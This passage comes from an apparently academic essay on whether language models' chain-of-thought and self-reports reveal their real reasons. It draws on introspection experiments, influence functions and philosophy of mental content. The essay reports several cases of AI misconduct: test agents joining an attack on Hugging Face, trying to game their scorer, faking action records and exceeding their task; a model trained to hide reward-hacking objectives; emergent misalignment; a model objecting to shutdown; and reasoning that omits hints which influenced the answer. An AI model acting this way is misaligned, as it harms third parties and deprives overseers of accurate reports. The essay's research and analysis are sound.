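The studies have well-known weaknesses. Nisbett and Wilson admit that they chose situations where they expected people to be wrong, although they add that their own predictions about what would influence people were no better than their subjects' reports. Critics objected that they never defined the mental processes that people supposedly can't report, and that several of the studies used inappropriate statistical tests. A reanalysis of one related study found clear evidence that people had access to what had influenced them.

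*Telling Just What We Know* (2025) argues that sceptical readings of the stocking study misidentify what introspection is supposed to reveal. One way to develop this objection is to distinguish reasons from other causes. Nobody treated a pair's being on the right as a reason to choose it. Perhaps its position made the last pair seem better, and shoppers chose it because they believed it was better. If so, "it was the best quality" correctly states their motivating reason, even though the belief was false. Their mistake was to deny that position had influenced them, which is a mistake about how they came to have that reason.

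The choice-blindness experiments are harder to explain this way. In *Failure to Detect Mismatches Between Intention and Outcome in a Simple Decision Task* (2005), Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues showed 120 people pairs of photographs of faces and asked which face they found more attractive. The experimenter then handed over the chosen photograph and asked for reasons. In three of the fifteen rounds, he used a card trick to hand over the other one. People noticed immediately only about 13% of the time. Otherwise they explained a choice they hadn't made, and some mentioned features that only the rejected face had, such as earrings, which can't have been reasons for their original choice.

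This shows that a fluent and sincere explanation can come from something other than the choice it is supposed to explain. It doesn't show that people lacked access to their reasons when they chose, since someone holding a photograph may just describe what he likes about the face in front of him.

### Hints in the question

A model can state its reasons before or after it answers. An explanation given afterwards can be wrong in the same way as the shoppers' interview answers. Claude 3.5 Haiku, for example, said it had carried the 1 in a sum that it had apparently worked out differently. Chain of thought looks more promising because it comes before the answer and can help produce it.

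*Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Chen et al., 2025) tested whether a model's chain of thought mentions what influenced its answer. The study planted six kinds of hint in multiple-choice questions, including an expert's supposed opinion and grading code that gave away an answer. According to *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026), Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hints that had influenced it only 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 39% of the time. In tasks where training had taught a model to exploit such hints for reward, its chain of thought mentioned doing so in under 2% of cases.

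Young repeated the experiment on twelve openly available reasoning models, using 498 questions and the same six kinds of hint, each pointing to a wrong answer. Young counted a hint as having influenced a model if the model gave the suggested answer with the hint but a different answer without it. This happened 10,276 times.

Young then used two methods to decide whether the chain of thought acknowledged the hint. In the first, Claude Sonnet 4 judged whether the reasoning depended on the hint to reach its answer. In the second, a program searched for phrases such as "the professor believes" and counted any match as an acknowledgement. Three other models judged the cases without a match. The table leaves out the sixth kind of hint, which moved the suggested answer to the top of the list and so added no text to acknowledge.

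| Hint | Acknowledged, according to Claude Sonnet 4 | Acknowledged, according to the phrase search and panel |
|---|---|---|
| The model supposedly gave this answer before | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| A Stanford professor believes this answer | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| Hidden-looking data contains an answer key | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| The grading program expects this answer | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| Someone got this answer through unauthorised access | 79.4% | 88.4% |
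| All influential hints | 69.7% | 82.6% |

The professor hint, which is closest to the case of the confident user, produced the largest disagreement between the two methods. This is probably because models nearly always mentioned the professor but often presented their answer as the result of independent work. Similarly, a person who says, "My boss likes this plan, but I support it on its merits," mentions her boss's opinion without giving it as her reason. Claude's question was therefore better for attributing reasons, though Claude could judge only the text.

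The models also differed widely, from 39.7% of influential hints acknowledged by ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% by DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, as judged by Claude. A model's size hardly predicted its score. DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8%, almost twice what Chen and colleagues had found. Young's suggested explanations are that the new hints were more explicit, that the model may have changed and that the judges used different criteria. Each percentage therefore applies to one model on one test, and there is no general rate at which models report their reasons.

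A hint can also influence a model without being its reason for an answer. The professor's opinion might only have made the suggested answer look better, as position might have done for the stockings. If the model then found an argument for that answer that seemed good, its chain of thought might correctly give its motivating reason and omit only how it came to find the argument convincing.

Users often see only the final answer, where models acknowledged the hint much less often than in their reasoning. A simple keyword search found signs of the hint in about 87.5% of the reasoning texts but only 28.6% of the answers. For OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and zero. Young concludes that models systematically suppress the acknowledgement. The figures don't establish this, because a short answer leaves out most of the working even if the model isn't suppressing anything. They do show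 that someone who reads only the answer will often miss signs of the hint that appear in the reasoning.

Planted hints are artificial, and models may treat them differently from ordinary influences. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) therefore looked for inconsistencies on standard questions without hints. One such inconsistency was giving the same answer to two contradictory questions, with a different argument each time. For example, a model might say "yes" when asked whether one river is longer than another, and "yes" again when the rivers are swapped, citing different facts. At least one of those arguments looks like a justification for an answer the model was going to give anyway. Models trained to reason at length did this less than others, but still did it.

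### Does the written reasoning produce the answer?

A chain of thought can mention every relevant consideration without affecting the model's answer. Lanham and colleagues tested for this in 2023 by cutting a model's reasoning short or inserting mistakes, then letting it answer. *Dissociation of Faithful and Unfaithful Reasoning in LLMs* (2024) summarises this and similar work as showing that models can reach the correct answer despite such changes. Answers depended on the text much more in some tasks than in others.

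If a model gives the same answer after its written reasoning is removed, that is weaker evidence than it seems that the reasoning went unused. The same problem arises when removing a single internal state leaves the answer unchanged. A model that could have answered an easy question without any working may still have used its working on this occasion. The remaining text might also contain enough clues for the model to reconstruct the argument. A changed answer is more informative. For example, when the grid-playing agent that Okcu and colleagues studied was given borrowed reasoning, it usually preferred the move that reasoning supported, so the text clearly could determine its choice.

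Even then, the text may not contain the whole explanation. Claude 3.5 Haiku's written steps on the cosine problem may have determined its final answer, but the model derived a figure from the user's hint and presented it as the result of a calculation. Experiments that edit the text can show whether the stated steps affect the answer, but not what produced those steps.

Young describes an argument by Baker and colleagues that a chain of thought can be very useful for monitoring even if it doesn't mirror the model's computation, provided that it correlates with the behaviour people are worried about. Researchers call this property monitorability, and it may not last. In September 2026 OpenAI stated that the monitorability of chain of thought had declined in GPT-6 Astra, its new flagship model, so rates measured on older models are not a safe guide to newer ones.

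### Asking a model about an inserted thought

Comparing a report with a planted hint tests only whether the model mentions something in its input. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026) tested whether a model can report on its internal states by putting known concepts into the activations of Claude models and asking what they noticed.

For each of 50 words, Lindsey recorded the model's activations just before it answered a request to talk about that word, then subtracted the average for other words to get a direction for the concept. He then told the model that researchers might insert "thoughts" into its network, added one of these directions to its activations and asked whether it detected anything. A trial counted as a success only if the model replied coherently, reported detecting a thought before mentioning the word, and named the right concept.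 If the order hadn't mattered, the model could have succeeded by noticing that it was talking about bread, for example, and inferring that someone had inserted the concept.

At the best strength and layer, Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded about 20% of the time. In 100 trials without an insertion, it never claimed to detect a thought. Lindsey also repeated the insertions with unrelated questions to which the normal answer was "no", and found that they didn't simply make the model say "yes" more often.

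Most trials failed. In one, after Lindsey inserted "ocean", the model denied detecting a thought and then remarked that the ocean was calm. The concept had affected what the model wrote, but the model could not report it. Even in successful trials, the model often added descriptions of how the thought felt, which the experiment could not confirm, so a correct report can come with an invented explanation.

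Lindsey sets four conditions for genuine introspection. First, the report must be accurate. Second, it must depend causally on the state it describes, so that a different state would have produced a different report. Third, this dependence must not run through the model's own earlier words. Fourth, the model must represent the fact that it is in the state, not merely put the state into words. The experiment tests the first three conditions but gives only indirect evidence of the fourth.

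### Noticing something without knowing what

*Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (2026) repeated the experiment on two large open models, with less favorable results. The models could often detect that researchers had inserted a concept, but they couldn't reliably identify it. They tended to guess concrete, pleasant and typical things, above all "apple". Correct guesses appeared later in the reply than wrong ones, as if the models had a default guess and gave the right one only when the inserted concept overrode it. The paper compares the models to Nisbett and Wilson's subjects, who also gave plausible answers when they didn't know the real ones.

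Some of Lindsey's own results fit this explanation. "Apple" was also among the most common words when a version of Claude Opus 4 reported thoughts that nobody had inserted. At a high strength, random directions that stood for nothing in particular led Opus 4.1 to report a thought in 9 of 100 trials. But a detector that ignored content couldn't by itself explain how often Opus 4.1 named the right one of 50 concepts. The inserted concept would also have to influence the naming, perhaps just by making its word more likely.

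*Latent Introspection* (Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues, 2026) gives more direct evidence that the content of a model's internal states can reach its reports. The researchers inserted concepts into a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model while it processed an earlier part of a conversation, then asked it about them later. The model normally denied that anything had happened. But when they converted the activations in its middle layers into word scores, they found clear signs of detection, which faded in the last layers. When they first gave the model a document arguing that AI introspection is possible, its detection rate rose from 0.3% to 39.9%, while false alarms rose by only 0.6%.

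The experiment also measured how much the model's guesses revealed about which of nine concepts had been inserted. If the concepts were equally common, perfect identification would give log₂ 9, or about 3.17 bits of information, and random guessing would give none. The model's guesses gave 0.61 bits, or 1.05 bits with the encouraging document. The reports therefore carried some information about the inserted concept, but even with the document they carried only about a third of the maximum. The result also shows that a model's denial can be unreliable evidence of what its activations contain.

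None of this concerns reasons yet. A person can know she is thinking about money without knowing whether money is why she took a job. To report a motivating reason, a model would have to identify which state led to its action. Another of Lindsey's experiments comes closer to testing whether a model can do this.

Lindsey put the word "bread" into Claude's side of a conversation where it made no sense, then asked whether the model had meant to say it. Claude normally said it was an accident. But when Lindsey also inserted the concept of bread into the activations from before the word appeared, Claude tended to accept the word as intended. Since the text was the same both times, Claude's answer depended on its earlier internal state, not only on whether "bread" made sense in the text.

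That is real evidence of access to something internal. It also shows a limit, because in both versions Lindsey had written the word, and the inserted state hadn't produced it. Claude seems to have checked whether it had a state that matched the word, and treated a match as a sign that it had meant to say it. This would normally be a sensible test, but it misses Davidson's distinction between having a reason and acting on it. A model that used it would claim any reason it had that fitted its reply, whether or not it had acted on that reason. People in the choice-blindness experiments were in a similar position when they explained why they had chosen a photograph that somebody else had swapped in.

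### Why did the agents attack Hugging Face?

In August 2026 investigators had to attribute a motive to AI agents in a real case. OpenAI had been testing agents on ExploitGym, a set of hacking tasks, when about 700 of them joined an attack on the company Hugging Face. METR, which evaluates the capabilities and risks of AI systems, tries to explain why in its *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). It investigated at OpenAI's offices with a researcher from Redwood Research.

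METR concluded that the agents seemed mainly to want to find out how the program that scored their work operated, although wanting to steal the answers to their tasks was an obvious explanation. It drew on about 1,300 transcripts, which included the agents' chains of thought, and on tens of thousands of messages and files that the agents had sent each other.

METR had AI analysts read the transcripts of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour and list every motive they expressed. The analysts found an interest in the scorer in 97 transcripts, in finding solutions or records of other attempts in 89, in shared infrastructure or credentials in 66, in opportunistic exploration in 44 and in helping other agents in 21. When METR asked for each agent's primary motive, the analysts chose understanding the scorer for about 60 agents and finding solutions or records for about 30.

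Of the 100 agents, 97 expressed one of the two leading motives and 89 expressed the other, so at least 86 expressed both. As with Davidson's poisoner, a list of motives can't show which one an agent acted on. The analysts identified the primary motive by judging what the text emphasised. METR also warns that the two categories overlap, because an agent might have wanted records of other attempts to learn how the scorer had treated them.

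The agents' situation and behaviour provide better support for METR's conclusion. Each task asked for a "flag", data proving that the agent had broken into its target. Within hours, the agents had worked out how to generate flags without breaking in. If flags were all they wanted, they could have submitted them and stopped. But they believed that the scorer would read their transcripts and reject a flag obtained in the wrong way, so a way to fool the scorer was more useful to many of them than another flag. OpenAI's scorer made no such check, but the false belief could still be part of their reason, just as the man with the hoover could act on a false belief about his evening.

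There is also some reason to take the chains of thought seriously. The agents were very interested in faking the record of their actions, but METR saw no similar interest in manipulating their written reasoning. The agents often wrote openly about cheating and going beyond their task. One justified continuing by writing "task impossible, peers doing it". This makes deliberate deception in the reasoning less likely, but it doesn't rule out the kind of omission that Chen and Young found, which can happen without any intent to deceive.

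METR acknowledges that the classification is uncertain. It had no time to inspect the results carefully, and its analysts were instances of GPT-5.6 Sol, the same model as about 5% of the agents in the attack. These analysts made errors and often adopted the point of view of the agent whose transcript they were reading. METR also found that many agents had no clear idea of how the attack would help them and joined in the hope of finding something useful. An explanation that gives those agents one definite aim may be more specific than the aims they had.

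The investigators also could not test their explanation by experiment. They had no access to the internal model behind about 95% of the agents, which OpenAI had deactivated. With access, they could have given new agents the scorer's code at the start and checked whether they still tried to get into Hugging Face, or its equivalent in a simulation. Ward and colleagues propose this kind of test, and the fixed outcome here would be that the agents have the information they wanted. METR has a well-supported account of what the agents as a group were mostly after, but much weaker grounds for saying why any one of them joined.

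### When a self-report is good evidence

An admission in a chain of thought is usually stronger evidence than silence. Suppose that before reading a model's reasoning about a proof, we think there is a 50% chance that the user's confidence influenced its verdict. Suppose also that models acknowledge such an influence 54% of the time, as they did with Young's professor hint, and never claim one that didn't occur. If the reasoning then says nothing about the user, the chance of an influence falls only to

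(0.5 × 0.46) / (0.5 × 0.46 + 0.5) ≈ 32%.

Chen and colleagues found a rate of 25% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet across all their hints, and at that rate the probability would fall only to about 43%. These rates come from planted hints on multiple-choice questions and may not apply to proofs. But as long as models often leave out what influenced them, a model's failure to mention a consideration is only weak evidence that the consideration had no influence.

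A stated reason deserves more trust when the model needed its written working to reach the answer. Suppose a model writes that step 4 of a long proof divides by zero, then rejects the proof. A researcher can delete that line from the model's working, or replace it with a claim that step 4 is sound, and see whether the verdict changes. If she instead repairs step 4 in the proof itself, and the model drops the complaint and approves the proof, its report depends on the flaw it describes. She can also ask a second model, which hasn't seen the first one's reasoning, why someone might reject the original proof. If it gives the same explanation, that explanation may still be true, but it doesn't show that the first model has any special knowledge of its own reasons.

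A model's explanation of a reply it has already given is usually weaker evidence, because a plausible explanation is easy to construct from the conversation. People at least tend to act in line with the reasons they have given, so their explanations are useful as commitments even when they may be inaccurate about the past. A model's explanation is more than a construction only if it draws on the activations that led to the reply, and only an experiment on the model's internals can test that directly.

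A researcher could run a model twice on the same valid proof from the same confident user. In one run she would weaken the internal state that represents the user's confidence, and in the other the state that represents the proof's validity, keeping only pairs of runs in which the model still answers "correct". She would then stop intervening, leave the altered activations in place, and ask the model in the same words why it approved the proof. The text of the two conversations would be identical up to the model's explanation. If the model said "because every step follows" both times, its explanation wouldn't depend on which state had been available when it judged the proof.

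If the explanations did differ, the model might still be doing what Claude seems to have done with "bread", which is to report whichever suitable state it finds, without any information about what that state did. To rule this out, she could do another run that leaves both states in place but blocks one of them, say validity, from influencing the reply. If the model still cited validity, it would be reporting a reason it had but didn't act on. Only if it stopped citing validity, while that state was still there, would it be giving the kind of answer we want when we ask a person why they did something.

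## Does a model's training belong to the causal history of its reasons?

Blocking one of a model's internal states can show what that state did on one occasion. But the state has its effects only because of the model's weights, which training produced. Some philosophers think that giving someone's reason for an action already involves describing how experience shaped that person. If they are right, knowing what happened on that occasion could never be enough to identify a model's reasons.

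### Triggering and structuring causes

A thermostat turns on the heating when the temperature drops below 68 degrees Fahrenheit. Fred Dretske calls the drop a triggering cause. It explains why the heating came on then, but not why the thermostat turns on the heating instead of the washing machine. The thermostat does that because someone wired it that way, and what that person did is the structuring cause. Ludwig (1993), in *Dretske on Explaining Behavior*, uses this example to introduce Dretske's theory before criticising it. Dretske's own example, in *Psychological vs. biological explanations of behavior*, is a computer cursor. Moving the mouse triggers the cursor's movement, while the hardware and programming are its structuring causes.

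Like Davidson, Dretske holds that reasons explain behaviour by causing it. But he thinks behaviour is a process in which an internal state, C, causes a movement, M. Biology can explain what triggered the process, while a reason explains why C causes M and not something else.

Dretske thinks a reason can do this because of how learning gives states their content. A state indicates a fact if, under certain background conditions, the state occurs only if the fact holds. When learning connects the state to a movement because of what it indicates, the state acquires the function of indicating that fact. It can then malfunction and so misrepresent, and Dretske counts such states as beliefs.

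Here is how this might work for the user's proof:

1. Early in training, a pattern of activation happens to occur when a proof is valid.
2. The training algorithm changes the weights so that the pattern raises the score of "correct". This reduces the error because the proofs that produce the pattern are valid.
3. Much later, a user submits a valid proof, the pattern occurs, and the model replies "correct".

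The user's message triggers the reply. What the pattern indicated during training is a structuring cause, and on Dretske's theory "because it was valid" refers partly to that. (Real patterns would only make validity more likely, so the theory would need a weaker notion of indication.)

Ludwig objects that if you became convinced that someone had existed for exactly five minutes, you would still explain what he did by his reasons, although he had no past in which to learn anything. He also argues that beliefs have no fixed effects. The belief that you have insulted me might lead me to do nothing, to hit you or to plot your downfall, depending on what else I think and want. If learning connected the belief to one of these responses, the belief's content wouldn't explain the others.

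Dretske could say that learning gives a state a flexible role instead of a single effect, but Ludwig doubts that simple reinforcement could do this. Language model training may be a better candidate because it adjusts billions of weights over very varied text. It can therefore give the same state different effects in different contexts, such as the answers "yes" to "Is this proof correct?" and "no" to "Is there a mistake?"

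Ludwig's most serious objection is that, on Dretske's theory, the pattern doesn't represent validity until training has connected it to the reply, so its representing validity can't explain why training made the connection. Training made the connection because the pattern already *indicated* validity. A defender might say that citing the content is a way of pointing to that earlier fact, but Ludwig asks why we shouldn't then cite the fact directly. The objection succeeds against Dretske's claim that content itself is the structuring cause, but it doesn't affect the more modest claim that facts about training explain why the model responds to proofs as it does.

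### Giving a reason and giving its history

The psychologist Bertram Malle separates explanations that give an agent's reasons from explanations that give the causal history of those reasons. Dretske's theory does not distinguish them. For Malle, the upbringing of the man who hoovers before breakfast, for instance, belongs to the causal history of his reason.

Malle and his colleagues found that people tended to cite reasons when explaining their own actions and relied more on causal history when explaining other people's. This makes sense, since we often know a stranger's background better than their thoughts. We are in a similar position with a language model when its developer has published something about its training but nobody has studied its activations.

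Saying that a model agreed with a user because raters had preferred agreeable replies has the form of a causal-history explanation. But it only gives the history of a *reason* if the model had one, such as an aim of pleasing the user, rather than just a habit of agreeing. Someone who hears that a model "was trained to agree" could easily take this as its motive. *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* reports an argument by de Graaf and Malle that people assign human traits to artificial agents and so expect the kind of explanations they give for human behaviour.

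Ordinary usage therefore distinguishes a reason from its history, which supports Malle over Dretske. But the history might still help determine what the reason is.

### Why Swampman might have no reasons

The strongest argument that history is necessary concerns representation. A state can be part of a reason only if it represents something. If what the state represents depends on its history, a system without the right history doesn't have the reason, no matter how it behaves.

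Davidson illustrated this in 1987 with Swampman, a creature formed when particles collide and, by coincidence, produce an exact physical replica of him. Swampman talks about philosophy and goes home to Davidson's house, and even Davidson's family can't tell that anything has changed. Nearly everyone agrees that Swampman doesn't remember Davidson's wedding, since he wasn't there. Davidson's own theory of content implies that Swampman has no thoughts at all.

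Many theories of content lead to the same conclusion. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* describes a family of theories on which a state's content depends on functions, which depend on what something was selected for. These theories are attractive mainly because they explain error. A damaged heart that can't pump blood still has the function of pumping it, because hearts were selected for pumping. Similarly, a state can have the function of responding to cats even when crumpled paper sets it off. If we looked only at what the state responds to now, we might conclude that it represents "cat or crumpled paper", and its response to the paper would not count as an error.

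This is a good reason to take history seriously, and it applies to models. A researcher may find that an internal state responds to valid proofs and to some elegant but flawed ones. The state might represent validity, sometimes incorrectly, or it might accurately represent something else, such as looking like a valid proof. Several theories count learning as a form of selection, so they can use the model's training to decide between these interpretations.

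Defenders have two main replies to people who find it absurd that Swampman has no thoughts. Dretske tries to weaken the intuition by imagining that a storm in a junkyard assembles a replica of his old car, except that its "fuel gauge" doesn't move with the level in the tank. Nobody designed the gauge to do anything, so there is nothing it fails to do, even though we might want to call it broken. Others compare thought to water. A liquid could look and taste exactly like water without being H₂O, and our impression that it is water wouldn't make it water. Swampman may likewise only seem to have beliefs.

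The two replies show that Swampman can't by itself refute theories on which content depends on history, but they don't show that those theories are true. Some philosophers instead give up part of the theory. *Functions and mental representation* uses a genetic version of Swampman to reject theories that rely on evolutionary history. *Teleosemantics & Swampman*, a forum post, proposes that Swampman's thoughts have content because we can still understand them well by treating them as optimised to match the world. This proposal is closer to Dennett's intentional stance than to a historical theory of content.

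### How training might give a network its subject

Cappelen and Dever explore how theories of this kind would apply to AI. "Without content, there are no reasons," they write, and they think that researchers who look for content in a network's computations are looking in the wrong place. They compare this to studying the atoms and threads of a banknote to find out what makes it valuable. (In more careful passages they allow that internal states do some of the work.)

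They suggest that the output of SmartCredit, the fictional network that gave Lucie her low credit score, is about credit risk because programmers trained the network to match labels of high or low risk. The suggestion comes from Saul Kripke's theory of names, in which "Napoleon" refers to Napoleon because a chain of uses leads back to the naming of a particular baby.

Mislabelled training data makes it hard to tell what a network has been anchored to. Suppose a programmer labels three reliable customers, A, B and C, as high risk. She has anchored the network to high risk if what counts is the property she meant to mark, but to "high risk or one of A, B and C" if what counts is the property the labelled cases actually share. Cappelen and Dever would choose whichever interpretation gives the system's users the most knowledge, so a change in how people use the system could change what its outputs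 mean.

Selection theories face a related problem. A frog snaps at small, dark, moving things and gets food this way. Does the brain state that triggers the snap represent something small, dark and moving, or does it represent food? The prey's appearance and its food value both helped to explain why evolution favoured frogs with that state. Karen Neander's theory gives the first answer, because the frog's eyes don't respond to nutritional value. Theories that focus on the benefit to the frog tend to give the second.

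A model that raters rewarded for assessing proofs correctly is in the same position as the frog, because it won approval by detecting signs of validity. On Neander's approach, its state seems to represent something about the proof, since the raters' opinion wasn't available when the model read the proof. On an approach based on benefit, the state might instead represent what raters will approve. So even with a complete record of training, we couldn't choose between the labels "the proof is valid" and "an expert would approve of this proof" without also choosing a theory of content.

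### Two networks with the same weights

Suppose two companies start with the same untrained network and show it the same proofs in the same order. One uses labels from a program that checks validity. The other asks people to mark the proofs they like, and by coincidence they like exactly the valid ones. Because the labels are identical, the two networks receive the same updates and end up with the same weights.

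These networks provide an argument against history:

1. Given the same message, the networks have the same activations and the same scores for every possible reply. Any intervention has the same effect on both.
2. If what a state represents helps to cause replies, then a difference in what it represents should make some difference to the replies or to the effects of interventions.
3. The networks' different origins make no such difference.
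4. So a network's origin is not part of what its states represent, at least in the sense in which content helps to cause replies.

A defender of history will reject step 2. If both networks approve a flawed proof that people would like, she can say that the first has made a mistake while the second has correctly detected a proof that people like. Different standards apply to the two networks, and this difference needn't show up in their behaviour. She can add that biologists also classify things by their history, so a kidney that has stopped working is still a kidney.

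But Cappelen and Dever's comparison with money helps her opponents here. A perfect forgery and a genuine banknote differ in value because of their origins, yet a ticket machine accepts both, so the genuine note's origin doesn't explain why the machine accepted it. If content resembles value in this respect, it can't explain why the model wrote "correct" on this occasion, as causalism requires a reason to do. Dretske tried to avoid this result by giving content a role in setting up the process, but Ludwig's objection about timing is a serious problem for his theory.

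The dispute affects only some attributions. Both sides can agree on which state raised the score of "correct", the one that responds to the proof or the one that responds to the user's tone, because the answer is the same for both networks. They disagree about finer questions, such as whether the state that responds to the proof represents validity or approval.

In practice, networks with identical weights nearly always share an origin. Cappelen and Dever imagine training a network in Oslo to recognise ducks and emailing it to Austin, and every copy of a commercial model is made in much the same way. A historical theory can say that each copy inherits its content from the original. A true Swampman network, which got the same weights by chance, is extremely unlikely. For a model with a billion 16-bit weights, the chance of producing a given set of weights at random would be 1 in 2 to the power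 of 16 billion.

### Tracing an output to its training data

A model's weights don't record which examples produced them, so researchers have to reconstruct this part of the training history. Training-data attribution estimates how much individual examples contributed to an output. The most direct method would be to remove an example, retrain the model and compare the outputs, but doing this for millions of documents would take too much computation.

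Influence functions estimate the result without retraining. Suppose training has found the weights θ that minimise the average loss, a measure of error. Now give one example, z, a small amount of extra weight, ε. The best weights change at the rate

dθ/dε = −H⁻¹ ∇L(z),

where ∇L(z) is the gradient of the loss on that example, which gives the direction in weight space that increases its loss fastest. H is a matrix that describes how the slope of the average loss changes as the weights move, so it reflects how strongly the rest of the data resists a change. If f measures the output, for example as the log probability of "correct", the influence of z is

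I(z) = −∇f · H⁻¹ ∇L(z).

Consider a toy model with one weight, θ, trained on four ratings, 1, 1, 0 and 0, where 1 means that a rater wanted agreement. Its loss on a rating x is ½(θ − x)², so the best weight is the average rating, 0.5. Here H is 1, and the gradient for a rating of 1 is 0.5 − 1 = −0.5. The training loss is an average over four ratings, so adding a second copy of one of the 1s means setting ε to ¼. The formula predicts that θ will rise by 0.5 × ¼ = 0.125, to 0.625. Retraining on all five ratings gives 0.6. The results differ slightly because the formula is a linear approximation around the original weight.

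The approximations are much rougher for language models. With a billion weights, H would have a billion billion entries. *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (Grosse, Bae and colleagues, 2023) replaces H with a simplified version that treats the layers separately, considers only some of the weights, and filters the documents before comparing them. Large models also don't reach a unique best set of weights, so the method is better at estimating what would happen if training continued from the present weights, with the example counting slightly more or less, than what would happen if training started again from scratch.

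With these simplifications, Grosse and colleagues studied models of up to 52 billion weights. Influence was usually spread over many documents, so most outputs weren't copies of a few memorised passages. In smaller models, the most influential passages often just shared words with the output, while in larger models they more often shared its theme. One prompt led a model, speaking as an AI assistant, to object to being shut down. For the largest model, the influential passages included fiction about AI systems that wanted to survive. Grosse and colleagues thought this fitted abstract imitation better than memorisation, and they found no sign of elaborate planning. But such stories could give a model either a habit of playing a character or an aim that it acts on, and influence functions don't distinguish the two.

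Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues later applied a related method to a model with 8 billion weights, without filtering its training text of more than 160 billion tokens. They report in *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining* (2024) that their method was the best at finding passages that affected the model's answers, but that a conventional text search was better at finding passages that stated the relevant fact. A passage that states the answer may therefore have had little effect on the model's giving it, although in larger models the passages that affected answers were more likely to be ones that stated the fact.

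In *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024) compared the training documents that most influenced models' answers to factual questions with those that most influenced their answers to simple mathematical ones. The models had 7 and 35 billion weights. The most influential documents often contained the answers to the factual questions, but usually not to the mathematical ones. For mathematics, the same documents tended to influence answers to many problems of the same type, often by showing how to solve them. If a model's verdict on a proof had influences like these, that would be some evidence that the model wasn't repeating a memorised verdict, but it wouldn't show that the model used the method in those documents on this occasion.

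### Auditing a model with a hidden objective

In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) tested whether investigators could discover an objective that training had given a model. Their model was the one that answered "chocolate" when Lindsey and colleagues asked it about soup. Besides giving it the fictional documents about reward models' biases, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues trained it to exploit some of these biases and to hide this when asked.

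Four teams investigated the model without knowing how Marks and colleagues had trained it. Three had access to its weights and training data, and all three discovered the objective. Their methods included examining the model's features, provoking it into revealing answers and searching the training data. The fourth team could only exchange messages with the model and failed to discover the objective.

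The exercise can't show whether access to the weights or access to the data mattered more, because there were only four teams and each had either both or neither. Searching the data was also unusually informative, because the documents described the biases openly. In ordinary training, an objective might emerge from millions of ratings without any document mentioning it.

More importantly for attributing reasons, the researchers found in their own tests that the model also exploited biases it had only read about and had never been rewarded for exploiting. One would expect this if the model aimed to do whatever reward models rate highly and had learned from the documents what that was, but not if it had only a separate habit for each rewarded behaviour.

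Only someone who knows what training rewarded can run such a test, because others can't tell which behaviours are new. Even then, if the documents led the model to expect that chatbots behave in these ways, it might have been imitating that description without wanting a high score. Giving the model documents in which reward models score a behaviour highly but chatbots never show it would help to distinguish the two explanations.

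### When narrow training has broad effects

An accurate description of what a model learned to do can still be a poor guide to what it will do next. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley, Tan and colleagues trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which an assistant wrote code with security flaws and didn't mention them. When asked selected questions unrelated to code, the resulting model gave malicious or hostile answers about 20% of the time. Some of these answers said that AI should enslave humans, an opinion that appeared nowhere in the examples.

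The researchers then changed the requests so that the user asked for insecure code for a computer security class. The assistant's code was just as flawed, but training on it no longer had the broad effect. So a list of the behaviours the training encouraged wouldn't have predicted the difference. What the examples implied about the assistant seems to have mattered too.

OpenAI researchers looked for the cause inside such models in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025). They compared the models' activations before and after training and found several features that had become more active. The most important, which they called the "toxic persona" feature, responded strongly to quotations from morally dubious characters. Strengthening it in the original model produced hostile answers, and suppressing it in the altered models reduced them. Training on a few hundred examples of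 good behaviour undid most of the change.

The code examples made the feature more active, and the feature then helped produce answers on other subjects, which connects the training history to the occasion history. This connection still doesn't identify the model's reason for any of those answers. The feature may correspond to a trait, like bad temper in a person, or the model may be continuing the sort of text a villain would write. In the second case, the model could represent the villain's motives without sharing them, as a novelist can.

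### Rewarded behaviour and acting for reward

Knowing how a model was trained is most useful for deciding which reasons to test. If human raters scored a model's verdicts on proofs, a researcher should suspect that it learned to please them. This is less likely if a checking program supplied the scores, although the model could still have learned flattery from ordinary text. Training records can also be evidence against an explanation. A model is unlikely to have exploited a grader's secret bias if nothing in its training or prompt could have revealed that bias.

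A model doesn't necessarily act for the sake of reward just because training rewarded what it does, as Alex Turner argues in *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022). Reward helps determine how training changes the weights, which makes certain behaviour more likely whether or not the model represents reward. Similarly, people evolved a taste for sugar because it helped their ancestors survive and have children, but they don't eat sugar in order to have children.

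Dretske's theory does not support the mistaken inference about deployed models. As Ludwig explains it, a basic desire for something is a system's tendency to strengthen whatever connections led to it. A network in training has such a tendency towards reward, at least if we count the training algorithm as part of the system. But a deployed model's weights are fixed, so nothing strengthens its connections when it pleases a user. By this definition, the desire would end with training, although the behaviour that the rewards produced would continue.

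A model can nevertheless come to represent reward and aim at it, and the model that Marks and colleagues trained may be an example. The evidence was how it behaved in situations where it had never received a reward. The model that approves the user's proof might have the same record of rewards whether training had given it an aim of assessing proofs correctly, an aim of winning approval, or a habit without any aim.

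## Which differences between people and trained networks matter?

A model that agrees only out of habit, with no aim behind it, may not have a reason for anything it says. Some philosophers think the same is true of every trained network, because networks lack something that people bring to their actions. Others think the differences between people and networks only affect how we find out about reasons. Each difference should be judged separately, because one that makes reasons harder to find doesn't show that there are none.

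### Does explainable AI give a system's reasons?

Philosophers first debated this question about systems simpler than chatbots, such as classifiers, which sort inputs into categories. A classifier might separate loan applicants who will probably repay from those who won't. Explainable AI researchers try to explain why such a system reached its result, often without examining its internals. One popular method, LIME, starts with a single decision, such as refusing a loan to a man called Steve. It builds a much simpler, linear model that gives the same result for Steve and behaves like the original for similar applicants. It then reports what mattered in the simple model, for example that Steve would have got the loan with a higher income.

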